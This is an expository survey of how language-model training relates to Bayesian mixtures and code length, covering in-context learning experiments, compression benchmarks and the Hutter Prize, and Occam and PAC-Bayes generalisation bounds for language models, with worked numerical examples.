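In one test they shuffled the labels of the 64 tokens in the known encoding, without changing the network's weights or the mixture's prior. Both predictors then decoded the tokens into the wrong pairs, whose two symbols no longer follow independent chains. The mixture can only fit two independent chains, so its redundancy per token approaches a fixed limit, 2.237 bits for sources of depth 4. After 1,024 tokens, the redundancy was 2.299 bits per token for the mixture and 2.309 for the Transformer. The relabelled source is still a Markov chain on 64 tokens, so a mixture over all such chains would eventually learn it. A strong prior saves many bits when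 it is right, but here it adds more than two bits per token, however long the text is.

Another test replaced one or both transition matrices after 256 tokens. The extra losses from the two symbols add up in the mixture, so replacing both matrices should add twice as much loss as replacing one. Feder and Urbanke predicted an extra 0.345 bits after 1,024 tokens and measured 0.350. The result confirms that the network had learned to separate the two symbols, but not that it updates exactly like the mixture, because any predictor that handles the symbols separately and in the same way would show the same doubling. The full loss curve after the change also followed the mixture's closely.

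When a token occurs for the first time, the text contains no example of what follows it. With a shared base, other contexts still provide information. In these cases, at depth 1 and after 64 tokens, the mixture gained 0.799 bits over a uniform guess and the Transformer gained 0.793. With a uniform base there is nothing to gain, and the Transformer's gain was below 0.0005 bits.

The last test examined copying, which means raising the probability of a token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Feder and Urbanke trained one network on ordinary texts and another on texts with shuffled tokens, from which it could learn frequencies but not copying. At depth 0, where order carries no information, the network trained on ordinary texts did slightly worse, as the mixture predicts. At depth 3, after 64 tokens, using the order saved 0.263 bits for the Transformer and 0.262 bits for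 the mixture.

The networks are small, with at most 26 million weights, and the sources are synthetic. Agreement in loss does not show that a network computes a posterior. Feder and Urbanke propose that attention collects the relevant counts and that the feed-forward layers convert them into a forecast, but they did not check this inside the networks.

### Does next-token training favour simple models?

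*In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty et al., 2025) analyses the same training objective without assuming a prior. It treats the network's weights as a learning algorithm, whose fitted model is represented by the network's activations after reading some data. The losses along a sequence then add up to a prequential code length, so training minimises the average of this length over many datasets. A short code requires a model that fits well and can be learned from few examples. The paper concludes that training jointly minimises error and model complexity.

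Summed loss exactly equals prequential code length, but a conclusion about a dataset's complexity must also count the length of the learning algorithm, because a complete description of the dataset includes it. Elmoznino and colleagues state this condition and treat the added length as nearly zero for a short program such as gradient descent. A trained Transformer is much longer. Two million 16-bit weights take 32 million bits, whereas the answers to 100 guesses in one of their tasks take at most 634 bits without any compression. The weights can be shared among many datasets, but it takes 320,000 datasets to reduce their share to 100 bits each. The training objective does not count these bits.

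The models such a learner fits are therefore simple relative to its weights, but may be complex in absolute terms. Suppose every training text is one of two long random strings. A perfect learner identifies the string at the first position where the two differ and predicts the rest without error. The code length is one bit, although the string has no short description of its own. In terms of the training loss identity, the learner favours whatever had a large weight in the training data, which includes simple models if simple sources were common there.

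Elmoznino and colleagues argue that their account is more general than the Bayesian one because it does not require the datasets to come from a well-defined distribution. This is true of the objective, which can be defined for any fixed collection of datasets, but not of performance on new datasets. If training repeats a fixed collection indefinitely, a network that has memorised it achieves the lowest loss. Any account of performance on new datasets must therefore assume something about how they resemble the old ones, and a shared prior is one way to state that assumption.

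The experiments support a narrower claim, that predicting unseen items teaches a network to avoid overfitting. They compared identical Transformers trained to predict either new items or items already in the context. The tasks were linear regression, regression on sums of sine waves, and Mastermind, in which the learner sees guesses at a hidden eight-digit code and must predict how many digits of the next guess are right. Networks trained to predict new items did better with short contexts, and their advantage was larger on harder tasks. With long contexts, the two did equally well. Given 15 noisy points from a curve, the networks trained to predict items already in the context fitted high-degree polynomials that followed the noise.

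In-context learning also beat a standard network trained from scratch by gradient descent on each small dataset. On Mastermind, though, gradient descent did better once there was enough data. Elmoznino and colleagues attribute this to underfitting by the Transformer, which has only one forward pass to fit the context, while gradient descent can continue for as long as necessary. GPT-4, by now an old model, did worse on Mastermind than a rule that predicts each answer according to how often it has appeared so far. Much smaller networks trained on Mastermind did far better than GPT-4. GPT-4 was told to answer immediately, without written reasoning, so the experiment tests prediction from context alone.

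### Coin flips in language models

Nobody knows the sources and prior behind a corpus of human writing, so nobody can compute the mixture that a deployed language model should match. Researchers therefore test models on prompts for which they know what a sensible Bayesian would predict. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) asked open models such as Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Mistral to predict coin flips. With no flips in the prompt, every model favoured heads. Telling base models what percentage of flips landed on heads made little difference, and they still gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80%. Instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow requests, did somewhat better.

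Examples had more effect than instructions. Three flips in the prompt improved the predictions considerably, although even 100 did not remove all of the error. Some of the improvement may have little to do with the particular coin. In *When Thoughts Become Memory*, Chlon and Huang (2026) express the expected number of bits a context saves as the information it provides about the outcome, plus a correction to the model's prior, minus whatever the model fails to use. If coins are fair on average but the model starts at 70% heads, correcting the prior alone saves 0.126 bits per flip.

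To study how the models update, Gupta and colleagues showed them 50 flips from a coin with 75% heads, followed by 50 from a coin with 25% heads. They fitted a Bayesian rule that multiplies all earlier counts by a factor γ at each new flip. An ordinary mixture of coins has γ = 1, but the best fit was 0.88 for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and 0.47 for its instruction-tuned version. At γ = 0.88, the discounted counts never add up to more than about eight flips. For a coin with 75% heads, the estimate would therefore keep varying by about 0.11 in either direction, however long the prompt.

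Gupta and colleagues attribute most deviations to poor priors rather than faulty updating. Discounting older evidence is hard to reconcile with a prior over coins with fixed bias, but it makes sense if the prior includes sources that change. Human documents switch topic, speaker and format, so a mixture learned from them should give recent tokens extra weight. Feder and Urbanke's networks were trained only on unchanging sources, and they adapted to a change as slowly as the mixture for such sources. The two results are consistent if each network learned how often sources change in its own training data.

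### The order of the examples

A mixture of coins gives every ordering of the same flips the same probability, a property called exchangeability. This implies that a model's forecast must not change on average when tokens it has generated are added to its context, because those tokens contain no new evidence about the coin. For example, after one *a* the Laplace rule gives another *a* a probability of 2/3. If the rule generates the next token, the forecast rises to 3/4 with probability 2/3 and falls to 1/2 with probability 1/3, so the average is still 2/3. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) used this requirement as a test.

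Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models up to GPT-4. Given 50 coin flips, most models passed when they generated 25 more, but models failed more often when they generated 100. On numbers drawn from a normal distribution, all but one of the models tested deviated clearly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on invented patient records written in words. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

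The results rule out an exact mixture of sources with independent tokens, but not every Bayesian mixture. Context tree weighting is also a mixture, and it gives *ababababab* a much shorter code than most other arrangements of the same letters. A model trained on human text should expect order to matter, even if the prompt's author knows that it does not. Falck and colleagues note that a small chance of leaving the coin-flip task at each step becomes large over a long continuation. A 1% chance per step reaches 63% after 100 steps. They also suggest that instruction tuning may explain the weaker results of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The training loss identity does not cover tuning with an objective other than log loss on text.

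Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that models violate exchangeability and ask how many bits the violations cost. Let b be the Bayesian forecast, q_g the model's forecast when the examples appear in order g, and q̄ the average of its forecasts over all suitable orders. Then

average over g of D(b‖q_g) = D(b‖q̄) + J,

where J is never negative and measures the loss from using one arbitrary order. J is zero if order has no effect.

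After 256 binary tokens, the expected excess loss on the next token was 0.020 bits for the open model Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights and 0.011 bits for the version with 14 billion. Both figures are small, but they are several times the roughly 0.003 bits per token that the Krichevsky-Trofimov rule loses at that point for not knowing the source. Chlon and colleagues had mixed each forecast with a 1% share of the uniform distribution, which can account for up to 0.0145 bits of the excess. With few examples, the averaged forecasts were closer to the Bayesian ones than to the observed frequencies. Replacing the activations that encode the counts changed the forecasts accordingly, so the model uses this information.

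The extra loss from depending on order varies a lot between tasks. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, averaging over 16 orders of the examples lowered the loss by only 0.003 bits per question and did not significantly change accuracy. When Qwen2.5 answered factual questions from a set of retrieved passages, averaging over their order lowered the loss by 0.15 bits per token, about ten times as much as for Llama 3.1.

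The order effects come mainly from the way Transformers encode position. Chlon and colleagues trained small Transformers without position information, and these gave the same prediction for every order of the examples. In Qwen2.5, restarting the position numbering at each example reduced the variation between orders about 21-fold. However, the same change severely damaged performance on a task where the first example had a special role, so removing position information is not a general solution.

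### The corpus as prior

The mixture in the training loss identity is a Bayesian mixture in which each source's prior probability is its share of the training texts. Log loss weights all texts equally, so the best network minimises the average redundancy under these shares, whereas a minimax predictor minimises the largest redundancy for any source.

The difference can be large. In the earlier single-token example, source 1 always emits *a*, and source 2 emits *a* or *b* with equal probability. The minimax mixture has a redundancy of 0.322 bits under both. If 99% of the training texts come from source 1, a perfect network gives *b* a probability of 0.005. Its redundancy is then 0.007 bits under source 1 and 2.83 bits under source 2. Averaged over the training texts, the redundancy is 0.035 bits, about a ninth of the minimax value, but under source 2 it is almost nine times that value.

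If a source makes up a share w of the corpus, the mixture loses at most log₂(1/w) bits on a text from that source, compared with predicting from the source's own distribution. For a share of one in a million, the limit is about 20 bits. It applies to the whole text, so the loss per token is negligible over a long document but can reach 0.4 bits over a prompt of 50 tokens. No such limit applies to a source with a share of zero, as the relabelled tokens showed.

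Real networks may do worse than the mixture on rare sources, because errors on these sources have little effect on the average loss that training minimises. An error of one bit per token on a source with a share of one in a million raises the average loss by a millionth of a bit. For the same reason, if a network is within 0.0024 bits of the mixture on average, its divergence on texts from a source with a share of 1 in 1,000 could still be as high as 2.4 bits per token. Feder and Urbanke expect networks to learn rare patterns last, and the shared-base results are consistent with this.

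Failing to match the exact prior can also help a network. Elmoznino and colleagues cite earlier experiments on linear regression in which networks trained on a sufficiently diverse set of tasks behaved as if their prior were more uniform than the training set. Such a network performs slightly worse on familiar tasks but better on new ones.

The redundancy-capacity theorem implies that developers could approach the minimax predictor with ordinary log loss by sampling training texts from each source in proportion to the least favourable prior. They would need a list of the sources and a way to generate texts from each. Feder and Urbanke had both for their synthetic families, but nobody has them for human writing.

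## Code length as a measure of a language model's quality

Researchers compare language models by their code lengths on the same text and report the results in several units. Some also add the bits needed to describe the model, which can reverse a ranking.

### Perplexity, bits per byte and compression rate

Suppose a model encodes a text of 1,000 bytes in 600 bits, and its tokenizer splits the text into 250 tokens. Four common figures describe this result:

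- *Loss per token* is 600 / 250 = 2.4 bits, or 1.66 nats, the unit that training software normally uses.
- *Perplexity* is 2 raised to the power of the loss per token in bits, here 2^2.4 = 5.28. A uniform choice among 5.28 tokens would give the same loss.
- *Bits per byte* is 600 / 1,000 = 0.6.
- *Compression rate* is the code length divided by the size of the raw text, 600 / 8,000 = 7.5%. Lower is better.

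Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, give the conversion

bits per byte = (tokens / bytes) · log₂(perplexity),

and dividing by 8 turns bits per byte into the compression rate.

Now suppose that another model also needs 600 bits to encode the text, but its tokenizer splits the text into 200 longer tokens. Both models give the text the same probability, but the second model looks much worse per token, with a loss of 3 bits and a perplexity of 8 instead of 5.28. Bits per byte and compression rate are the same for both, because the number of bytes does not depend on the tokenizer.

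The ranking can even reverse. *Information Capacity* (Yuan, Shao and Li, 2025) measured base models, meaning models without instruction tuning, on a mixture of books, web pages, code and papers. The last three columns below are calculated from the paper's figures.

| Base model | Bytes per token | Bits per token | Perplexity | Bits per byte | Compression rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.105 | 2.822 | 7.07 | 0.687 | 8.59% |
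| Qwen3 8B | 4.225 | 2.868 | 7.30 | 0.679 | 8.49% |
| GLM-4 9B | 4.353 | 3.027 | 8.15 | 0.695 | 8.69% |

Llama has the lowest loss per token, but Qwen3 uses the fewest bits per byte of text. The comparison is approximate because each model was evaluated on 1,024 of its own tokens per document, which made Qwen3's passages about 3% longer.

The number of bytes per token also varies with the text. The tokenizer used in *Know Your Limits* (Badger and Neligeorge, 2025) averages 3.92 bytes per token on general web pages and 2.82 on mathematical ones. A loss of 2.6 nats per token would therefore equal 0.96 bits per byte on the general pages and 1.33 on the mathematical ones.

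Even bits per byte depend on how much context the model gets. If a document is longer than the context window, evaluators often cut it into separate pieces, and the tokens at the start of each piece are hard to predict. Overlapping windows reduce the problem but, as Biderman and colleagues note, can multiply the computation. The effect of context can be large for an ordinary compressor. Delétang and colleagues found that LZMA2, the method behind the 7-Zip program, reduced a billion bytes of Wikipedia to 23.0% of their size when it processed the whole file, but only to 50.0% when it processed the file in pieces of 2,048 bytes.

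### Three scores for three questions

A model can reach a code length of almost zero on any text if someone has built the text into it. The three ways to prevent this give different scores.

| Score | What counts | Protection against memorised text | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out code length | The loss on new text | The model has not seen the text | How well does this model predict such text? |
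| Two-part length | The loss plus the size of the weights | Memorised text takes up space in the weights | Is it worth sending this model along with this text? |
| Prequential length | The loss on each item before training on it, plus the training program | Each loss comes before the learning | How efficiently does this procedure learn from this text? |

Someone choosing between two models already stored on disk needs only the held-out score. Adding the code length of the weights would only account for storage the models already occupy. The two-part length is the right score for the original MDL question of whether a model is part of the shortest description of one particular text. A researcher comparing training methods would use the prequential length.

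### When do 14 gigabytes of weights pay off?

In 2023, Delétang and colleagues reported both held-out and two-part rates on enwik9, the first billion bytes of a March 2006 copy of English Wikipedia. They counted two bytes per weight and gave the models the text in pieces of 2,048 bytes. The last column shows how much text each model would have to compress before its total length, weights included, matched that of LZMA2 on the whole file.

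| Model | Weights | Rate, weights free | Rate, weights charged | Break-even with LZMA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Transformer, 3.2 million weights | 6.4 MB | 17.0% | 17.7% | 0.11 GB |
| Chinchilla 1B | 2 GB | 11.3% | 211.3% | 17 GB |
| Llama 2 7B | 14 GB | 8.9% | 1,408.9% | 99 GB |
| Chinchilla 70B | 140 GB | 8.3% | 14,008.3% | 952 GB |

Llama 2 compresses the text to 8.9% of its original size and LZMA2 to 23.0%, so Llama 2 saves 0.141 GB per gigabyte of text. Its weights take 14 GB, so the saving equals their size after 14 / 0.141, or about 99 GB of text, assuming both rates stay the same on the longer text.

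Of the four models, only the small Transformer saves more space on a single gigabyte than the model itself takes up. It had the advantage of being trained on the first tenth of the test file. It learned little that applied to other data, and it expanded photographs to more than twice their original size. Llama 2 reduced the same photographs to 53.4% of their original size, against 58.5% for the image format PNG, and speech recordings to 23.1%, against 30.3% for the audio format FLAC. It had trained mainly on text, so it must have picked up the regularities of each image or recording from the context.

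The break-even point depends heavily on which compressor the model is compared with. Llama 2 would break even with LZMA2 in pieces of 2,048 bytes at 34 GB of text, but with the best specialised compressor for this file, which reaches 11.1%, only at about 640 GB. Storing the weights in 4 bits would lower the break-even with LZMA2 from 99 to 25 GB if the loss stayed the same. Chinchilla's 7B version reached 10.2%. The 70B version improves on this by 1.9 percentage points, but its weights take up another 126 GB, and it would have to compress 6.6 terabytes of text to make up for them.

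Training corpora are larger than one gigabyte of Wikipedia. According to Badger and Neligeorge, DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion weights and trained on 15 trillion tokens. At four bytes per token, that is 60 terabytes of text. Storing the weights at two bytes each would add only about 2.2 percentage points to the compression rate for the whole corpus. So even if a model's weights take up far more space than they save on one gigabyte of Wikipedia, the weights and the compressed text together can still be a short description of the full training corpus.

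### The Hutter Prize

The AI researcher Marcus Hutter sponsors the Hutter Prize, a contest to compress enwik9. The score includes the size of both the compressed text and the program, which may not fetch outside information. Entrants may not use graphics processors, as Fraser notes in *The Hutter Prize* (2026), and must stay below 10 GB of memory and about 50 hours of running time.

The record on the organisers' page, *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, is 110,793,128 bytes, or 11.1% of the original. Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll set it in September 2024 with fx2-cmix. A new record earns €500,000 times the fraction by which it shortens the old one. The minimum improvement is 1%, so the next winner needs fewer than 109,685,197 bytes. *cmix-obias*, a newer submission descended from fx2-cmix, includes a small pretrained network whose weights take up 23,002 bytes.

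The Hutter Prize rules allow programs that work only on enwik9. This is fair in a two-part code, because any information about the file that the program contains adds to the program's size. A record is therefore evidence that enwik9 has a short description, but only weak evidence that the program would compress other text equally well.

A neural network has now compressed enwik9 to a smaller size than the prize's record, though not within the prize's limits. *tufazip* (He, 2026) reached 105,388,353 bytes, including the decoder, using a Transformer with 163 million weights as the only predictor. At two bytes each, the weights would take 326 MB, about three times the size of the entire result. *tufazip* avoids sending them by using an almost pure prequential code. Instead of the final weights, the archive contains only a 4.33 MB starting point for training, which is a smaller network stored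 at about one bit per weight.

An eligible entry of this size would earn about €24,400. However, according to *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB* (Downing, 2026), tufazip needs two Nvidia B200 processors and takes about a week to compress the text and another week to decompress it. Downing adds that a dozen hybrid compressors, which don't rely on a neural network alone, can beat its score.

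### Compressing text from July 2026

*Uncheatable Eval*, published in September 2026, measures code length on held-out text without counting the bits needed to encode the model's weights. It covers 80 base models and 7,000 texts from July 2026, with 500 in each of 14 categories: five kinds of scientific paper, five kinds of code and documentation, English and non-English encyclopedia articles, news, and English fiction. All models received the same passages, cut so that none was longer than 3,584 tokens under any of eight tokenizers.

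Gemma 4 31B had the best overall compression rate, 6.00%, or 0.48 bits per byte. The smallest model, SmolLM2 with 135 million weights, had the worst, 11.15%. Rates varied just as much between kinds of text. Gemma's rate was 3.16% on C++ code and 9.17% on fiction.

The overall rate is an unweighted average of the 14 categories, ten of which are technical, and this choice affects the ranking. Qwen3.5 35B came second with 6.24%, ahead of Mistral Small 24B with 6.28%. But Mistral Small had the shorter code in all four non-technical categories, so a benchmark with more news and fiction would have put it ahead.

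Most of the variation between models comes from size. For a model with P billion weights, the best-fitting curve for the rate over all the text is

3.200 · P^(−0.290) + 5.328 percent,

which accounts for 91.5% of the variation. It gives 8.53% for one billion weights and 6.97% for ten billion. Extrapolated to 100 billion, well beyond the largest model tested, it gives 6.17%.

The constant, 5.328%, depends on which models are in the sample, so the fits do not support reading it as the entropy of the text. For English fiction, the constant is 5.996% when the fit includes all 80 models but 7.475% when it includes only the best models at each size, even though the text is the same.

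Code length also shows how well a model uses its context. *Uncheatable Eval* measured how the rate changed over the first 32 kilobytes of scientific papers for 54 models. The table compares three models of similar size but different architecture. An attention-based model can access every earlier token, a recurrent model keeps a fixed-size summary of them, and a hybrid combines the two.

| Model | Architecture | Fall in rate from 1–2 KB to 16–32 KB, percentage points |
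|---|---|---|
| Falcon-H1 7B | Hybrid | 1.807 |
| Qwen3 8B | Attention | 1.700 |
| RWKV7-G1J 7.2B | Recurrent | 1.266 |

The recurrent model started 0.067 points ahead of Qwen3 and finished 0.367 points behind. Part of its disadvantage came from training, since older RWKV models trained on shorter contexts lost more ground. A benchmark of short passages would have shown only the recurrent model's slight early lead.

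### Charging for computation

None of these scores includes the computation needed to make a prediction. Yuan and colleagues propose one that does, which they call information capacity:

(S − B + b) / log₂ F.

S is the size of the raw text in bits per token, B is the code length per token, and F is the number of arithmetic operations per token. The offset b is constant for each dataset and equals −24 for the mixed text. For Qwen3 8B, the result is (33.80 − 2.868 − 24) / 33.85 = 0.205.

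The same calculation gives 0.178 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.229 for GLM-4 9B. GLM-4 has clearly the highest score of the three, despite having the longest code per byte, because its tokens are longer and it needs fewer steps to process the same text. Across the 56 models in the study, the amount of text per token almost determines the score, with a correlation above 0.98. Similar-sized models differ by at most 0.333 bits per token in code length, but the latest tokenizers differ by up to 2.59 bits in the text each token covers.

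Rewarding longer tokens is reasonable in a measure of efficiency, but the offset exaggerates the effect. Yuan and colleagues chose it so that models of different sizes in the same series would get nearly the same score. Without it, GLM-4's lead over Llama would be 5% instead of 29%. The score depends on computation only through its logarithm, so ten times as many operations lower the score by only about 9%.

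The constancy within a series lets developers predict the loss of a large model from a single small one. Yuan and colleagues used Qwen1.5 with 0.5 billion weights to predict the loss of the 72-billion-weight version with an error of 0.5%. Bits per byte is the clearer measure for comparing how well two models predict text.

### What can distort a code length

Contamination is the most serious threat to a held-out score. Qwen3 8B has an overall rate of 6.80% on *Uncheatable Eval*. If it had memorised a tenth of the text in every category and needed almost no bits to encode it, its rate would fall to about 6.1%, better than Qwen3.5 35B's. Testing on recent text reduces this risk but does not eliminate it, because a new article may copy an old one and developers do not always state when their training data end. The risk grows over time as the July texts enter training sets.

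Llama 2 does not need memorised text to reach a rate around the 8.9% it achieved on enwik9, although it had probably seen much of the old Wikipedia text in that file. *Uncheatable Eval* reports a rate of 8.03% for the model on encyclopedia articles from July 2026, three years after its release. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the newer test allowed more context and its articles may be easier to compress.

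One text can also correspond to several token sequences. A tokenizer may write *watermelon* as a single token, but the model also gives some probability to *water* followed by *melon*. The probability of the text is the sum over all such sequences, but evaluators count only the one that the tokenizer produces, so the reported code length can be too long but never too short. If that sequence has probability 0.010 and the others add up to 0.002, the reported length is 6.64 bits and the true length is 6.38 bits. A two-part code wastes bits in the same way when it uses only one of a text's codewords. The exact sum is usually infeasible to compute because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the length of the text.

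The choice of tokenizer also changes what a model learns. Delétang and colleagues trained Transformers on Wikipedia with different tokenizers. Compared with single characters, a vocabulary of 20,000 tokens improved the compression rate of a network with 200,000 weights from 22.9% to 19.3%, but worsened that of a network with 6.4 million weights from 13.6% to 16.4%. Bits per byte makes such models comparable, but it measures the model and tokenizer together.

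Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, usually makes its code for ordinary text longer. Yuan and colleagues found that the information capacity of Seed-OSS 36B fell from 0.176 to 0.160 after post-training. With the same tokenizer and computation, this corresponds to a rise from 2.61 to about 3.20 bits per token. Judged by code length alone, the assistant would look much weaker than the base model, although developers post-train models to make them more useful. *Uncheatable Eval* therefore tests only base models. Many commercial services cannot be tested this way because they do not reveal token probabilities.

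Code length also depends on the temperature, a setting that changes the model's distribution. Values below 1 sharpen the distribution and values above 1 flatten it. Qwen3 8B's code length is 2.87 bits per token at a temperature of 1, but 3.17 at 0.7 and 3.05 at 1.3. Someone who measures a model at the temperature its developer recommends for writing may therefore underestimate how well it predicts.

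A file compressed to about the ideal code length may not be decodable on another machine, because the receiver must compute exactly the same probabilities as the sender, and rounding differs between machines. Adler and Tang (2026), in *Synchronizing Probabilities in Model-Driven Lossless Compression*, used Llama 3.1 to compress 100 Wikipedia articles and 50 short excerpts from Jane Austen's *Emma* on one MacBook, then tried to decode them on another with a different chip. With ordinary arithmetic coding, none of the files decoded correctly.

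Their remedy is to round the probabilities coarsely and send extra bits that specify how to round values near a boundary. With a large enough tolerance, all the files decoded correctly, but the compression rate on a larger set of Wikipedia articles rose from 7.0% to 20.9%. The ideal length is still a valid measure of prediction, since it describes the probabilities on one machine, but it is a poor guide to how much disk space or bandwidth a language model would save in practice.

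### From many models to one

Researchers often justify code length as a measure of quality by showing that it correlates with results on other tests. In 2024, Yuzhen Huang and colleagues found that models that compress text into shorter codes also tend to score higher on tests of knowledge, programming and mathematics. Citing that work, Yuan and colleagues report that the correlation weakens when the compressed text is unlike the subject of the test. In *Uncheatable Eval*, the rank correlation between compression rate on technical text and accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU is −0.884 across 80 models.

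A correlation between compression rate and test scores across a wide range of models is good evidence that both measures reflect a common factor. Much of that factor may be model size, which accounts for most of the variation in compression rate and also tends to improve test scores. Because the correlation does not control for size, it is little help in choosing between two models of similar size.

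Models with similar overall rates can also have opposite strengths. Llama 2 7B and Falcon3 7B have almost the same overall rate (7.59% and 7.60%), but Falcon3 is much better on mathematics papers (6.52% compared with 7.47%) and much worse on non-English encyclopedia articles (12.74% compared with 8.98%). After controlling for the overall rate, the correlation between models' performance on code and on news is only −0.015.

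Two models can perform very differently on a task even when they compress the relevant kind of text almost equally well. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 8B have similar compression rates on code, at 3.68% and 3.63% on C++ and 4.82% and 4.74% on Python. On LiveCodeBench, a test of programming ability, Yuan and colleagues quote scores of 25.7 for Gemma and 57.5 for Qwen3 from the developers' own reports. The compression rates are for the base models, but the test scores probably also reflect post-training, which a base model's code length cannot measure.

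## Does a short description justify trusting a model?

A model that compresses one text well may still predict the next one badly. The argument for trusting a model with a short description is that few models have one, so a good fit to a large amount of data is unlikely to be luck. The model has probably captured a regularity of the source, and it should predict new data from that source about as well as it fitted the old.

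By the Kraft inequality, at most 2ᵏ models have descriptions of k bits or fewer. If the models are rules for answering yes-or-no questions, a rule that is wrong 10% of the time has a chance of 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶, of answering 1,000 independent questions correctly. There are at most 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, rules of 100 bits or fewer, so the chance that at least one rule this bad passes the test is below 10⁻¹⁵. With 2²⁰⁰ candidates, the same calculation gives a bound above 1, which is uninformative.

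### The Occam bound

The general result covers any finite or countable class of rules. Let L(f) be the description length of rule f in bits, n the number of independent examples, and δ the probability of failure that we accept. Each rule gets its own error threshold,

ε(f) = [L(f) · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)] / n.

If the true error rate of f exceeds ε(f), the probability that f fits all n examples is at most

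(1 − ε(f))ⁿ ≤ e^(−n · ε(f)) = δ · 2^(−L(f)).

By the Kraft inequality, these probabilities add up to at most δ over all rules, so with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule f that fits all the examples has an error rate of at most ε(f).

For a 100-bit rule, 1,000 examples and δ = 1%, the bound is (69.3 + 4.6)/1,000, or 7.4%. In a finite class of M equally long rules, L(f) is log₂ M. Yang and colleagues point out that making the class a million times larger adds only about 20 bits to L(f). In this example, that would raise the bound to 8.8%.

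A similar proof works for models that make some mistakes. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average over independent examples can fall below its expected value. If the loss always lies in an interval of width Δ, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every model satisfies

expected loss ≤ average training loss + Δ · √([L(f) · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)] / 2n).

If the 100-bit rule gets 5% of the 1,000 examples wrong, this bound guarantees a true error rate of at most 24.2%. A sharper bound, which measures the gap between the observed and true error rates by their Kullback-Leibler divergence, gives 17.8%.

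Both bounds hold for all models at once, so they apply no matter how someone found the model. But the description language must be fixed before the data arrive. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, a 2026 paper on AI agents that do machine learning research, applies the same reasoning to agents that consult a validation set repeatedly. If everything an agent learned from that set fits into a 20-bit message, only about a million final models are possible. With 10,000 validation examples, we can then be 99% confident that the true error rate exceeds the measured one by at most 3 percentage points.

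### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") extend the result from single models to distributions over models. The user fixes a prior P before seeing the data and may then choose any distribution Q. The bound applies to the average loss of models drawn from Q, and D(Q‖P) replaces L(f), apart from a small term that grows with log n.

For example, identifying one of a million equally weighted settings of a network takes about 20 bits. If 1,000 of them predict equally well and Q spreads its weight evenly over these, D(Q‖P) is about 10 bits. Grünwald and Roos connect this to the observation that networks that generalise well tend to lie in flat regions of weight space, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the fit, so the weights can be described with low precision.

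### Bounds for language models

A useful Occam bound is hard to obtain for a language model because log loss has no upper limit and the weights usually take too many bits to describe. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues overcame both problems in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) and obtained the first bounds for language model pretraining that were better than the loss of uniform guessing.

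"Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models" limits the loss by mixing each prediction with a small share α of the uniform distribution. With GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and α = 0.1, no token can take more than about 18.9 bits. To shorten the description, the paper uses a restricted form of training called SubLoRA, in which a fixed random projection expands a short list of adjustable numbers into low-rank changes to randomly initialised weights. The description needs only the random seed, the short list at low precision and a few settings.

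The results below are for a GPT-2 architecture with 124 million weights, trained on web pages. Each document counts as one independent example. Uniform guessing would take 15.62 bits per token.

| Compression | Guaranteed loss, bits per token | Validation loss, bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| SubLoRA | 12.12 | 10.53 |
| Low-rank changes only | 13.09 | 11.21 |
| Random projection only | 14.59 | 13.85 |
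| Ordinary training | 70.76 | 4.35 |

The ordinary network predicts far better than the others but has no useful guarantee. The SubLoRA network does have one, but it often produces ungrammatical text, and its most probable next token is only guaranteed to be wrong at most 96.4% of the time. Four larger networks, with up to 849 million weights, have slightly better guarantees of 11.95 to 12.10 bits.

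Counting tokens instead of documents makes the bounds much tighter. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) uses Azuma's inequality, which allows each token to depend on those before it, to obtain non-vacuous bounds for Llama 2 models with up to 70 billion weights, stored at 2 to 4 bits each, on a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens. At 2 bits per weight, the largest model takes 140 billion bits. If the loss has a range of 18 bits, the penalty for description length is about 3.6 bits per token. With documents of 1,000 tokens each, counting documents instead of tokens would make the penalty about 32 times larger.

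The token-level guarantee is also narrower. It concerns how well the model would predict, on average, if the source generated a new next token in each context that occurred in the data. It does not cover new contexts. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues argue that memorising the token that occurred is still not enough to predict well, because the next token is often quite unpredictable even in a known context. They also found that compression damages a model's recall of memorised facts sooner than its recognition of patterns.

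### Does the guarantee improve with scale?

At a fixed number of bits per weight, larger models have longer descriptions, although in practice they usually predict better. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, addressed this with the code mentioned in connection with epiplexity, which describes a student network by the bits needed to select its training samples. They used a bound that Marc Finzi and others had published in 2025. In nats per token, it is

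expected loss ≤ training loss + C · ln V + (Σ + √2) · √C,

where C is essentially the model's description length divided by the number of training tokens, V is the vocabulary size and Σ depends on how much the loss varies.

Suppose developers train on 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for getting the lowest loss from a given amount of computation. At 4 bits per weight, C is 0.139 and the term C · ln V is 1.50 nats with GPT-2's vocabulary, whatever the model's size. At 1 bit per weight, the term falls to 0.38 nats. Requential codes take about 1 bit per weight at this ratio, and fewer as models grow. The resulting bounds for models with up to billions of weights were tighter than those for 4-bit storage, even when rounding to 4 bits was assumed to do no damage. If the trend continued indefinitely, the bound on the gap between training and expected loss would shrink to zero.

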